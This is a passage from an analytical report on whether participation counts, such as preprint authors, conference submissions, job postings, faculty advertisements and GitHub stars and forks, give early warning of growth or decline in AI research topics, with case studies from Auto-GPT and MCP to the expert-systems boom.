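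Computer-science preprints show the same pattern, with high turnover. The number of people posting one nearly doubled, from about 156,000 in 2021 to about 309,000 in 2025, but more than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025. Two-thirds of the 2025 authors had posted their first computer-science preprint after 2021.

People who posted preprints in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, but many newcomers with low output offset this in the average. As a result, output per author explains only 1.1% of the growth in preprints from 2022 to 2025. This small share doesn't rule out an effect from AI writing tools. Li and colleagues name AI as one possible cause of the gains but do not estimate how much it contributed. They also cite a warning that studies may overstate AI's benefits if they date a researcher's use of it from the first paper with detectable AI text, because that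 paper is likely to fall in a productive period.

An author count also can't rule out that some of the growth in authors comes from people who would not have written a paper without AI. Other researchers have found in experiments that AI clearly saves time on writing tasks, and have found widespread use of language models in recent scientific manuscripts.

A sharper example is STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, which introduced new rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public under their names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. In November 2026 the conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about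 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

The limit could not have reduced the total much. The average active computer-science author appeared on 2.4 preprints a year in 2023–2025, so few people would want to send five papers to one conference. AI has produced many real proofs in this field, and some of the extra papers must report them, so the jump doesn't mean that half the submissions are worthless. But a forecaster who relied on the raw count would have concluded that interest in theory had doubled in a year, when part of the increase came from papers becoming easier to write.

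### Shares, newcomers and other remedies

Using a topic's share of submissions removes any inflation that affects all topics equally, but the share is still distorted if AI makes papers easier to write in some topics than in others. Suppose a topic has 1,000 of 10,000 submissions, and AI tools increase its submissions by 50% and everyone else's by 10%. Its share then rises from 10% to 13.2% with no change in the number of people interested in it.

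Counting people instead of papers would prevent a few prolific authors from creating a trend, but larger teams inflate that count too. Among preprint authors with the lowest output in 2025, 90% had a single paper with at least five authors. Counting each first author once avoids most of this problem.

A growing topic needs new people, so counting first-time authors seems useful, but the usual method of looking for an author's first preprint mostly finds experienced researchers. Li and colleagues found that roughly three-quarters of new preprint authors in computer science had already published elsewhere. Real beginners are also less likely to stay. When everyone on a paper was new to computer science, 52% of its authors published in the field again within three years, compared with 71% of newcomers who had an established co-author.

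For a forecast, it would be better to count people who are new to the topic, whatever their experience. A vision researcher who submits a first paper on language models has given up time that could have gone to vision, and that is harder to fake with AI than another paper from someone already in the topic. But analysts need to know who each author is, and the newest arrivals, who matter most for an early warning, are the hardest to identify. Li and colleagues linked 98% of the preprint authors who first appeared between 2010 and 2024 to a publication record, but only 89% of those who first appeared in 2025.

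Accepted workshops are the hardest of these counts to inflate. ICLR has a fixed 40 places, so a topic's number of workshops is already a share of the total, and AI-written papers cannot increase that total. NeurIPS also limits each person to two proposals. But the count is coarse. A single workshop is 2.5% of ICLR's list, so an analyst would have to combine several conferences before a change in one topic's share meant much.

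## What do job postings reveal about research plans?

Entering a competition or sending a paper to a workshop takes a researcher some time, but hiring someone costs an employer years of salary. Managers usually need approval for that money before they advertise, so a job posting is evidence of a plan that someone has agreed to fund. It also appears before the work does, because the employer still has to choose a candidate, who then has to start and get a result. Postings should therefore precede the employer's own papers, but they may not precede the field's, since many employers advertise to catch up with work that others have already published.

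Job postings also contain far more detail than an entrant count. Vague postings attract the wrong applicants, so even secretive companies describe the projects they are hiring for.

### What a posting hides

The number of postings is a poor guide to the number of people an employer will hire. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that one listing for a "Research Engineer" might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. They also note that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or new with nobody in it yet.

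Universities publish better figures on unfilled jobs than companies do. The Computing Research Association surveys North American computing departments every year. According to its *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments filled 303 of their 388 searches for assistant professors in 2025 (78%), but only 26 of 46 searches for associate professors. The most common reason for a vacancy, with 45 of 98 answers, was that candidates had turned the job down. Such a failed search still shows real interest, because the department made an offer. Counts of openings can also understate hiring, as when departments hired 122 postdoctoral researchers in 2025 after trying to fill 106 positions.

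Some postings are not genuine. Bernard's article in The Information, *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*, describes laid-off workers who found that many employers weren't filling the jobs they advertised. One advertising agency told a copywriter to check back in two weeks, and then in the summer. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is. A research lab could also end up advertising jobs it isn't filling if it froze its budget and nobody took down the old listings.

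Counts of job postings also miss people whom employers recruit without advertising. Fortune (2025) describes AI labs competing for individual researchers such as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Hiring one such researcher may change a lab's research more than filling dozens of advertised jobs.

Finally, most analysts count the jobs that are open on a single day, which overstates the share of jobs that take longest to fill. If a lab posts ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month, and fills the research jobs in 15 days and the sales jobs in 60, about five research jobs and 20 sales jobs are open on a typical day. Research makes up half of the new postings but only 20% of the open ones.

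The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a daily record of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026 according to its *Leading AI companies* page. An analyst with daily data can count new postings each month, measure how long each stays open, and spot jobs that a company lists repeatedly.

### What the leading labs were hiring for

In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at the leading AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, for their Epoch AI study. They compared the mix of roles at OpenAI and Anthropic with the mix a year earlier.

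| Share of open roles | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

Roles outside sales fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings over the year, but this doesn't show that the labs were losing interest in research. If total openings grew by more than about 20% (83 / 69 = 1.20), Anthropic was advertising more of these roles than before. Research jobs may also fill faster than sales jobs, in which case postings would understate research hiring.

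The counts behind the research shares are small. Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings connected with OpenAI's chip design and put them at 3% of its list, so OpenAI had roughly 700 openings. About 50 of those would have been in research, so a few new listings on one topic could double that topic's share of OpenAI's research openings.

The job descriptions were more informative than the totals. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build camera software for a battery-powered portable product. Another role involved running AI models on the device itself. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was developing a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. They also inferred that OpenAI was training robots in simulation, based on seven openings, and that Google DeepMind was building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, based on nine.

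For someone forecasting research, the most useful postings concerned reinforcement learning. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds realistic, long-running simulated settings for training agents. OpenAI was recruiting researchers to train systems with simulators and self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself. If a lab never publishes such work, its postings could reveal a research agenda that a count of papers would miss.

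### How well the inferences have held up

Epoch does not seem to have scored these inferences, and several are hard to score. OpenAI's device and chips were real projects, but OpenAI had announced both before Denain and Hutcheson looked. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, and in October 2025 it announced a partnership with Broadcom to produce chips of its own design. The postings confirmed that OpenAI was spending money on these plans and added details such as the camera, but they gave no early warning of the plans.

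The robotics openings are evidence of a programme, though a company can hire for a programme and later abandon it. OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2021, about two years after the team trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube.

The least reliable inference came from an absence of postings. Denain and Hutcheson found no chip-design openings at Anthropic and described it as a company that wasn't developing its own chips. But The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Anthropic may have made that plan later, or it may already have been pursuing it without advertising jobs.

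### Six Chinese companies

In June 2026, Epoch repeated the exercise for companies whose plans are harder for outsiders to follow. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) records which areas each of six companies was hiring for.

| Area | Companies with openings |
|---|---|
| Coding | All except MiniMax |
| Role-play and companion chatbots | All except Moonshot |
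| Image and video generation | All except DeepSeek |
| Speech | All except DeepSeek |
| AI for science | MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance, Alibaba |
| Robotics | Z.ai, ByteDance, Alibaba |
| Wearable devices and other AI hardware | ByteDance, Alibaba |
| In-car assistants | Alibaba |

Wu and colleagues conclude that start-ups concentrate on language models while the two large platform companies pursue a wider range of research. That is plausible, but differences in the number of postings probably exaggerate the contrast. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so it had fewer chances to mention a given area. A company may also work on an area in which it has no openings. MiniMax had none in coding, yet in October 2025 it had released M2, a model intended mainly for coding and for running agents.

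Wu and colleagues could check some of their commercial findings against company accounts. Most of Z.ai's openings for finding customers were in sales to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax's equivalent openings were mostly in marketing, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumer products. MiniMax also advertised jobs in San Francisco, London, Tokyo and other foreign cities, and it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai.

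This agreement shows that postings describe a company's business accurately. It isn't evidence that they predict anything, because the companies had earned the revenue before Wu and colleagues collected the postings. A better test would compare the June 2026 postings with revenue in 2027.

The postings were also better evidence that a company was doing something than of how much it was doing. In one advertisement, ByteDance asked for experience with Nvidia's software, and in another it gave priority to people who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. The company was evidently using Nvidia chips and exploring alternatives, but Wu and colleagues could not tell how far it had switched.

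### Faculty advertisements

Universities reveal their research plans when they advertise for professors, and Wills, a computer scientist, has counted those advertisements for more than a decade. For *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2023), Wills collected tenure-track advertisements from five sources between August and mid-November 2023, for jobs starting in 2024. Each position counts as one, split evenly among the topics in the advertisement, so a job that lists human-computer interaction, security, machine learning and robotics adds 0.25 to each. Wills then groups the topics into 16 areas.

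Wills estimated a third of the 879 positions in the 2024 data. When an advertisement says only "multiple positions", Wills counts four for the 100 top-ranked American departments and three for the rest, based on earlier surveys of what departments were seeking. In 2024, 42 top-ranked departments and 41 others used such wording, which adds (42 × 4) + (41 × 3) = 291 positions to the total.

The table below gives the recent results. The 2026 row comes from *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the recruitment site Academic Jobs. The article doesn't identify its data and is a weaker source, but the 33% fall in positions it reports since 2024 matches Wills's total.

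| Jobs starting in | Institutions advertising | Positions | Share in AI, data mining and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | Close to 1,000 | 18% |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% |

AI's share rose by eight percentage points between 2024 and 2026, but the number of AI jobs probably fell. If the same fraction of advertisements named a topic in both years, the number fell by about 8%, because the total number of jobs shrank faster than AI's share grew. A department head would learn from the share that AI had become a higher priority, but a doctoral student looking for a job in AI would learn more from the number.

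The Academic Jobs article also shows how easily a broad category can inflate a count. It begins by stating that nearly half of the positions were in AI-related fields, but it reaches that figure only by including the 21% in cybersecurity.

### Did the advertisements lead or follow the papers?

No study seems to have compared Wills's counts with publication trends, but the dates suggest that university hiring lagged behind the deep learning boom. For jobs starting in autumn 2015, Wills found that the leading areas were big data, security, and systems and networking. Universities advertised these jobs in the hiring season that began in autumn 2014, about two years after a deep network won the ImageNet contest. The big data group may have included some machine-learning jobs, so the lag could be shorter than it looks.

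AI did not overtake security as the most wanted area in job advertisements until autumn 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. By then, the number of papers at the five leading conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied had more than tripled since 2017. Wills writes that the rise in AI hiring both "reflects and leads" AI's growing impact on society, which is not a claim about papers.

Faculty hiring might still precede the next round of growth in papers. A professor who answers an advertisement in autumn 2023 starts work in autumn 2024, recruits doctoral students over the next year or two, and then publishes with them. This implies about three years between the advertisement and the extra papers, though nobody has measured the delay.

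The extra papers must come mainly from the students, because the professors are rarely new to their topics. In 2025, departments reported to CRA where 218 new assistant professors had come from. Of these, 38% had recently been postdoctoral researchers, 34% came from other universities and 17% had just finished a doctorate. Nearly all had probably already published on the topic they were hired for. When a university hires an AI professor from another university, its own count of AI papers rises while the field's total stays about the same.

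Universities also hire people to teach, which has little to do with where research is heading. In Wills's 2024 data, AI was the most wanted area at institutions that award doctorates, while security came top at those that offer only bachelor's or master's degrees. A forecaster should therefore count only the positions at doctoral institutions, which made up 538 of the 879.

Job postings may change how researchers label their work. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog about theoretical computer science, advised job applicants to tie their research to AI, data science or cybersecurity if they could. Applicants who take this advice may put AI in the titles of papers they would have written anyway. The postings would then seem to predict growth in AI research, even though part of that growth was only relabeled work.

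### Job postings across the economy

Economists have used postings from the whole labour market to follow the spread of new technologies. O'Kane (2024), in a paper on the website of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a common method of choosing a basket of skills that belong to a technology and searching job advertisements for them. The Stanford AI Index uses a version of this method every year to track AI job postings. The method works for a single technology and makes it easy to compare countries and industries.

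Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used online job postings to assess which emerging technologies were likely to be general purpose technologies. These are technologies, like electricity, that spread through many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The researchers note that earlier attempts to identify them relied on hindsight, so the answer came too late for managers choosing a strategy. They compared their approach with existing methods that use patents, and found that machine learning and related data science tools were relatively likely to be a general purpose technology.

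The paper was published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and the use of AI has since spread widely. That was early enough to be useful to a company deciding whether to invest in machine learning, but late for a researcher, because deep learning had dominated image recognition contests since 2013. The paper also treats machine learning as one group of technologies, so it could not have shown whether diffusion models or reinforcement learning would grow faster.

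Counts of job titles can also mislead, as happened with "prompt engineers", who write and test instructions for language models. In early 2023 Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year, and much of the press treated this as the start of a new profession. By 2025 few employers were using the title. Models had become better at interpreting loosely worded requests, and companies expected people in many other jobs to know how to write prompts. A count of job titles would have shown a boom and a collapse, even though mentions of the skill in the text of advertisements probably became more common.

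Research on prompting began before the hiring. Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, in January 2022, about a year before Anthropic's advertisement. One would expect this order if most postings outside research labs reflect companies adopting finished research.

AI may now be weakening the link between job postings and activity of any kind. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Smith (2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms were using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. If AI takes over part of the work of programmers and research assistants, a lab could post fewer jobs while doing more research.

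### One organisation or a whole field

Job postings are much better evidence of one organisation's next steps than of a whole field's direction. An analyst studying a single company can read each posting, compare it with the company's announcements and consider what the new employee would do. Even one posting for a camera engineer can support a conclusion. Nobody can read every posting in a field that closely, so forecasters have to rely on totals, which depend heavily on how much money employers have.

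Computer science departments advertised a third fewer jobs for 2026 than for 2024, yet NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 58% more papers in 2026 than in 2025. A field's share of jobs can rise while its number of jobs falls, as in cybersecurity. American cybersecurity postings fell by 26% to a four-year low, with a particularly large drop in leadership jobs (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*). Over roughly the same period, security's share of faculty positions rose from 18% to 21%. The number of security faculty positions probably still fell by about a fifth, so universities were cutting back on security too, but less than on most other areas.

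A forecaster using postings to forecast a whole field could count the organisations hiring for a topic instead of the jobs. One rich company can't inflate that count by posting 50 listings, and it doesn't matter whether a listing leads to one hire or ten. In June 2026, three of the six Chinese companies were hiring for robotics. A rise to five a year later would be a clearer sign of spreading interest than a rise in total robotics jobs, which ByteDance or Alibaba could produce alone.

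## Do repository forks and stars come before research growth?

GitHub stars and forks build up faster than job postings because anyone with a free account can add them, while job postings depend on employers' budgets. Early GitHub activity helps predict which individual papers researchers will cite. There is less evidence on whether it predicts growth in whole topics. In the best-documented case, new repositories began to multiply about a month before papers did.

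### What each count measures

| Count | What the user does | Cost to the user | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Clicks a button to bookmark or praise a repository | One click | Attention |
| Fork | Copies the repository to their own account | One click, plus the work of changing the copy | Intention to modify |
| Download | Installs the software | One command, which automatic systems may repeat many times a day | Use, including by machines |
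| Dependent project | Writes a program that needs the software to run | Days or months of work, and repairs when the software changes | Use that others rely on |

Publicity strongly affects how many stars a repository gains. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) describes one project that gained more than 1,800 stars in the week it received media coverage. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) found that repositories tend to gain the most stars just after release. Stars can also lead to more use. A survey cited in *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026) found that about three in four developers look at stars before using or contributing to a project.

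Forks take longer to appear than stars. Kazemian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Datasets for Lead-Lag Forecasting on Social Platforms*, followed three million repositories of published software. The typical repository got its first star 10 to 30 days after its first upload of code and its first fork after 100 to 200 days.

Forks and stars are not good guides to whether other software increasingly relies on a project. *Towards Using Package Centrality Trend to Identify Packages in Decline* (2021) examined 19,418 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It compared monthly trends in several counts with each package's centrality, a measure of how heavily the rest of npm depends on it. The number of dependents followed centrality most closely. Stars and forks moved with centrality in about half the packages and against it in the other half.

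### Stars and paper citations

Several studies have compared stars with citations using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put papers in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?*, matched papers from five AI conferences with their authors' own code. Guandalino and colleagues used a GitHub dataset that covers far more papers and, for each paper, added up the stars of every repository that mentioned it.

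| Study | Papers | Rank correlation | When the counts were taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 635 AI conference papers, 2015–2017 | 0.70 to 0.73, depending on the year | Stars and citations both in April 2019 |
| Guandalino and colleagues | About 33,000 papers, up to 2019 | 0.26 | Stars in November 2019, citations a year later |
| Guandalino and colleagues | About 95,000 AI papers, 2024–2025 | 0.37 | Stars in June 2025, citations when each paper was a year old |

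The highest correlations are the least useful to a forecaster because Fan and colleagues counted stars and citations on the same date, so their result can't show which came first. They also studied only leading conferences and only code by the papers' authors. In the larger dataset, a popular repository adds its stars to every paper it mentions, which probably weakens the correlation. The 2025 figure may also be too low because the newest papers had only a few days to collect stars.

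The correlation between a repository's stars and its paper's citations may be weakest for new papers, when early warning is most needed. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that stars and citations rose together for NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021, but generally more strongly for older papers. The correlation also varies by field. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that it was only about 0.17 in software engineering.

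Three studies went further and tested prediction. Guandalino and colleagues tried to pick the 1,000 papers out of 94,525 that would have the most citations after a year. Adding GitHub activity to a model that already used citations and author records raised precision by up to 12 percentage points. Their test is the strongest of the three because all the test papers came out after the training papers.

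In *Open-source code repository attributes predict impact of computer science research* (2022), Bhattarai, Ghassemi and Alhanai used the growth in a repository's stars to predict whether its paper would be among the most cited 10%. Their model reached an AUC of 80% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The training and test data therefore cover the same years, as ETO's did.

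Kazemian and colleagues predicted which repositories would have at least ten forks after five years, a threshold that 11% reached. Using a simple model and a single count from the first 30 days, they got an AUC of 69% with stars and 65% with forks, so early stars predicted later forks slightly better than early forks did. Combining stars, forks and code uploads raised the AUC to 75%, and a neural network reached 84%. They chose the test repositories at random, so the test data again cover the same years as the training data.

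None of the three studies shows that forks help predict research growth. Guandalino and colleagues combined forks with stars, issues and pull requests, so their result doesn't show how much forks alone contributed. All three studies predicted the success of individual papers or repositories, not the growth of topics.

### Auto-GPT and the growth of agent papers

Auto-GPT is a program that uses a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out with tools such as web search. After its release in spring 2023, it gained GitHub stars faster than almost any project before it. The paper counts below come from Khanbayov and Kurban's study of five leading conferences.

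| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Researchers at Princeton and Google post ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 30 March 2023 | Toran Bruce Richards releases Auto-GPT |
| Late April 2023 | Auto-GPT passes 100,000 stars |
| End of 2023 | Auto-GPT has roughly 150,000 stars; the year's conferences had 1 paper labelled "agents" |
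| 2024 | 12 papers labelled "agents" |
| 2025 | 51 papers labelled "agents" |

The stars came one to two years before the growth in conference papers, but much of that lead was publishing delay. A researcher who started work after seeing Auto-GPT could have submitted a paper to ICLR in September 2023, and it would have appeared in May 2024. Preprints came sooner, and by September 2023 researchers had posted two long surveys of language model agents.

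The stars also probably added little to what a well-informed observer already knew. ReAct was public five months before Auto-GPT, and the release of GPT-4 made such programs more capable and probably drove both the stars and the later papers. A fair test would compare forecasts made with and without the star count by people who already knew about ReAct and GPT-4.

The pattern over time was misleading too. Auto-GPT gained about two-thirds of its 2023 stars in its first month, then growth slowed sharply. An analyst tracking monthly new stars might have concluded by autumn that interest in agents was over, just before the number of papers began to multiply. The size of the surge didn't indicate the size of the research topic either. Within a month Auto-GPT had more stars than PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build their models, but only 12 papers carried the "agents" label the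 next year.

### A better-recorded agent topic

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) compared 33,319 repositories with 802 publications. The number of new repositories jumped in March 2025, and publications began to rise in April. Both peaked in March 2026, at 4,026 new repositories and 136 publications. The fall after that is probably due to delays in the data.

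More than half of the publications were preprints. Conference papers only started to increase in September 2025, about six months after repositories did. The median biomedical repository appeared 102 days before the median biomedical publication, but in finance the gap was 23 days.

Chidambaram and colleagues started with 131,727 active repositories containing code and kept those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes), which removed three-quarters of them. A forecaster in March 2025 would have had a harder job, because nobody could have known then which of that month's new repositories would eventually pass this filter.

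The repositories were also a poor guide to which questions researchers would study. Nearly 94% of them simply used MCP to build something, compared with 58% of publications. Security and privacy were the focus of 13% of publications but only 1.4% of repositories, so an analyst who ranked subtopics by number of repositories would have missed one of the main lines of research.

### PyTorch and TensorFlow

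Google released TensorFlow, a framework for building and training neural networks, in 2015. Facebook released its main rival, PyTorch, in January 2017. The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019) counted papers at major conferences that mentioned only one of the two, excluding papers by authors from Google and Facebook. The first two rows below show the sums of its figures for CVPR, NAACL, ACL, ICLR and ICML.

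Two later studies report other measures. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) gives download counts for each framework's official package on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) gives the number of Python projects that a GitHub search found for each framework.

| Measure | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PyTorch's share |
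|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2018 | 278 | 167 | 38% |
| Conference papers, 2019 | 285 | 588 | 67% |
| New GitHub stars, 2018–2019 | 13,700 | 7,200 | 34% |
| New job listings, 2018–2019 | 1,541 | 1,437 | 48% |
| Docker Hub downloads, up to 2022 | 75.6 million | 9.9 million | 12% |
| Python projects on GitHub, 2024 | 50,500 | 64,000 | 56% |

Researchers had largely switched to PyTorch by 2019, while TensorFlow was still gaining almost twice as many stars. The Gradient attributed the difference to companies, which had already built products on TensorFlow and valued its tools for running models on phones and servers. GitHub users include far more company programmers than researchers, so stars can reflect what industry uses even after researchers have switched to something else. In this case, the shift to PyTorch appeared in papers before it appeared in most other measures.

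Stars look like a better indicator when measured as growth rates. In autumn 2018 TensorFlow had roughly 110,000 stars and PyTorch roughly 19,000, so the new stars increased TensorFlow's total by about 12% and PyTorch's by about 38%. Comparing growth rates would have pointed to PyTorch, the framework researchers were adopting. But small projects often grow quickly in percentage terms. The growth rate also gave little or no advance notice, because researchers were writing papers for the 2019 conferences during the same months.

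Forks were no better than stars as an indicator of research direction. In 2025 TensorFlow still had about twice as many stars as PyTorch and nearly three times as many forks, years after most researchers had stopped using it. Both totals include people who have since lost interest, because few of them remove a star or delete a fork.

Star totals are especially poor at showing decline. A repository by Jun-Yan Zhu, Taesung Park and colleagues contains code for CycleGAN and pix2pix, two generative adversarial networks (GANs) from 2017 that turn one kind of image into another. It has more than 20,000 stars, but GANs' share of ICLR submissions fell as diffusion models took over. New stars per month would be a better measure, though a well-known repository can go on attracting students long after researchers have moved on.

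### Fake stars

People can also buy stars. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024 for two patterns:

- Low activity: an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. He and colleagues counted these stars only in repositories with at least 50 suspected fakes, because sellers often have a minimum order of 50.
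- Lockstep: a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least ten repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. Sellers who reuse accounts and promise quick delivery find this hard to avoid.

The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of all stars. To separate repositories that had bought stars from those that fake accounts had starred as camouflage, He and colleagues kept only the 18,617 where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and more than 10% overall.

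The method for detecting fake stars found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. The share of its accusations that were wrong couldn't be measured directly, but GitHub had deleted 90% of the repositories the method flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample. This evidence is indirect because some of the deletions may have been for malware or piracy rather than fake stars.

Purchases of fake stars surged in 2024. In July, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake star campaign. Most of the campaigns promoted short-lived malware, which a research forecaster would probably exclude. But among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues classified, AI was the largest category after spam and phishing, and many of the AI repositories accompanied academic papers or start-ups' products. Buying 500 stars would hardly change GitHub's totals but could double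 the number a small topic gains in a month.

Fork counts can also be inflated. About 7% of the accounts in these campaigns did almost nothing but star and fork repositories, which suggests that some sellers offer both.

### Coursework and AI agents

Some of the most heavily forked repositories have nothing to do with research. Jeff Leek's guide to sharing data with statisticians has more than 200,000 forks but fewer than 10,000 stars, because an online data science course told its students to fork it for practice. Very few ordinary projects have more forks than stars, so an analyst can treat such a ratio as a warning sign.

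AI agents are a newer source of noise. GitHub counted about 121 million new repositories in 2025, which brought its total to about 630 million. It doesn't say how many of the new ones agents made, but agents can now write a program and publish it in a new repository with little human help. They can also inflate fork counts, because outsiders usually have to fork a project before proposing a change to it. An agent that proposes small fixes to 100 projects may create 100 forks.

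Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth in any research topic's repositories comes from agents. It could matter for the MCP data, where almost half of the 33,319 repositories date from the first five and a half months of 2026. Any repository with 50 commits passed the filter, and a coding agent can make that many in an afternoon. If Chidambaram and colleagues had required three stars, three contributors and 50 commits all at once, only 3,703 repositories would have remained.

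One producer can also distort a subtopic's count. The number of MCP repositories about complying with the European Union's AI Act rose from 3 before 2026 to 307 afterwards. Their most characteristic words include "meok" and "labs", so a single organisation may have made many of them.

### Which repository count holds up best

The number of dependent projects is the most reliable of the four standard counts, because someone has to build something that needs the software. It suits topics that spread through shared software, such as tools for running language models or building agents. But those projects take time to build, so the count is better for confirming that a method has spread than for early warning.

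The number of separate people or organisations starting repositories on a topic is probably the best early-warning measure. It would reduce the effect of fake stars, coursework forks and producers who publish hundreds of repositories. An analyst could find these repositories through the papers mentioned in their README files, and track the topic's share of the total for AI. Nobody has tested this count as a forecast, and one person with several accounts could still inflate it.

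These counts will work better where researchers routinely publish code. Guandalino and colleagues found that repositories mentioned 77% of recent AI papers and nearly all of the most cited 1%, but missed almost half of the high-impact physics papers. Publishing code is also much less common in some fields close to AI. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues found code for more than 60% of NeurIPS papers from 2019 onward, but for only about 5% of papers at a leading robotics conference and 2.6% at a leading control theory conference in 2021. A lack of repositories on a new method for robots is therefore weak evidence that researchers are ignoring it.

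## Did the counts give warning of past AI booms and busts?

Participation counts would be most useful to planners just before a boom starts or ends, but in four past AI booms they mostly rose along with the boom, and none clearly fell before the bust had begun. Those booms were in expert systems, the neural networks of the late 1980s, generative adversarial networks (GANs), and neural radiance fields.

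### Expert systems

Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In the 1980s companies sold them alongside Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language used in most AI research. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on these companies, found that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the size of the industry in the same year. Attendance at the national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is easier to establish. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, writes that the boom raised attendance enough to bring AAAI a substantial income.

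The yearly record has to be pieced together from several sources. *AAAI-86* (Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues) describes the first conference, and *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (Stone, 1987) describes the trade show six years later. *AI Emerges From the Shadows*, a trade article from 1983, counts new companies. Two entries in the ConfIDent conference database, *AAAI 1986* (2023) and *AAAI 1990* (2023), give paper submissions. AAAI's news pages, including AAAI (1985) and AAAI (1993), cover most of the rest.

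| Year | Participation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 800 researchers at the first conference | Mazzetti and colleagues |
| 1981–1983 | More than 20 new AI companies | *AI Emerges From the Shadows* |
| 1984 | About 2,600 people at the tutorials | AAAI |
| 1986 | About 5,100 attendees and 110 exhibitors | Stone |
| 1986 | 817 papers submitted | ConfIDent |
| 1988 | 5,588 paid attendees, 96 exhibitors and 4,300 tutorial seats | AAAI |
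| 1990 | 892 papers submitted | ConfIDent |

New companies were an early sign of the boom. By 1983 more than 20 had appeared in two years, and according to the trade article, AI products were still several years away from having a major commercial effect. Attendance also rose steeply, but the earlier figures were already on a steep upward trend.

The bust is much harder to find in the counts. Sales of Lisp machines weakened around the end of 1986, and by spring 1988 Symbolics, the market leader, had reported losses for six straight quarters. Yet that August more people paid to attend the AAAI conference than had come in 1986. The number of exhibitors had fallen from 110 to 96, which might have been a warning, but the conference had also moved from Philadelphia to Saint Paul, a smaller market.

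A trend line would have been slightly more useful than the attendance figure alone. Attendance grew by about 720 people a year between 1980 and 1986, which implies about 6,500 in 1988. Actual attendance was 14% lower, so growth had slowed. But a line through two points is a rough guide, and it would still have predicted growth for 1990.

The clearest falls came later. In January 1989 AAAI noted that its membership was starting to shrink, though in spring 1991 it still described its growth since 1980 as very successful. Its conference exhibits earned $380,086 after costs in 1987 but only $11,093 in 1992, a fall of 97%, and tutorial profits fell by 85% over the same period. In March 1993 AAAI's finance committee said that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other areas. By then the press had been writing about an "AI winter" for several years.

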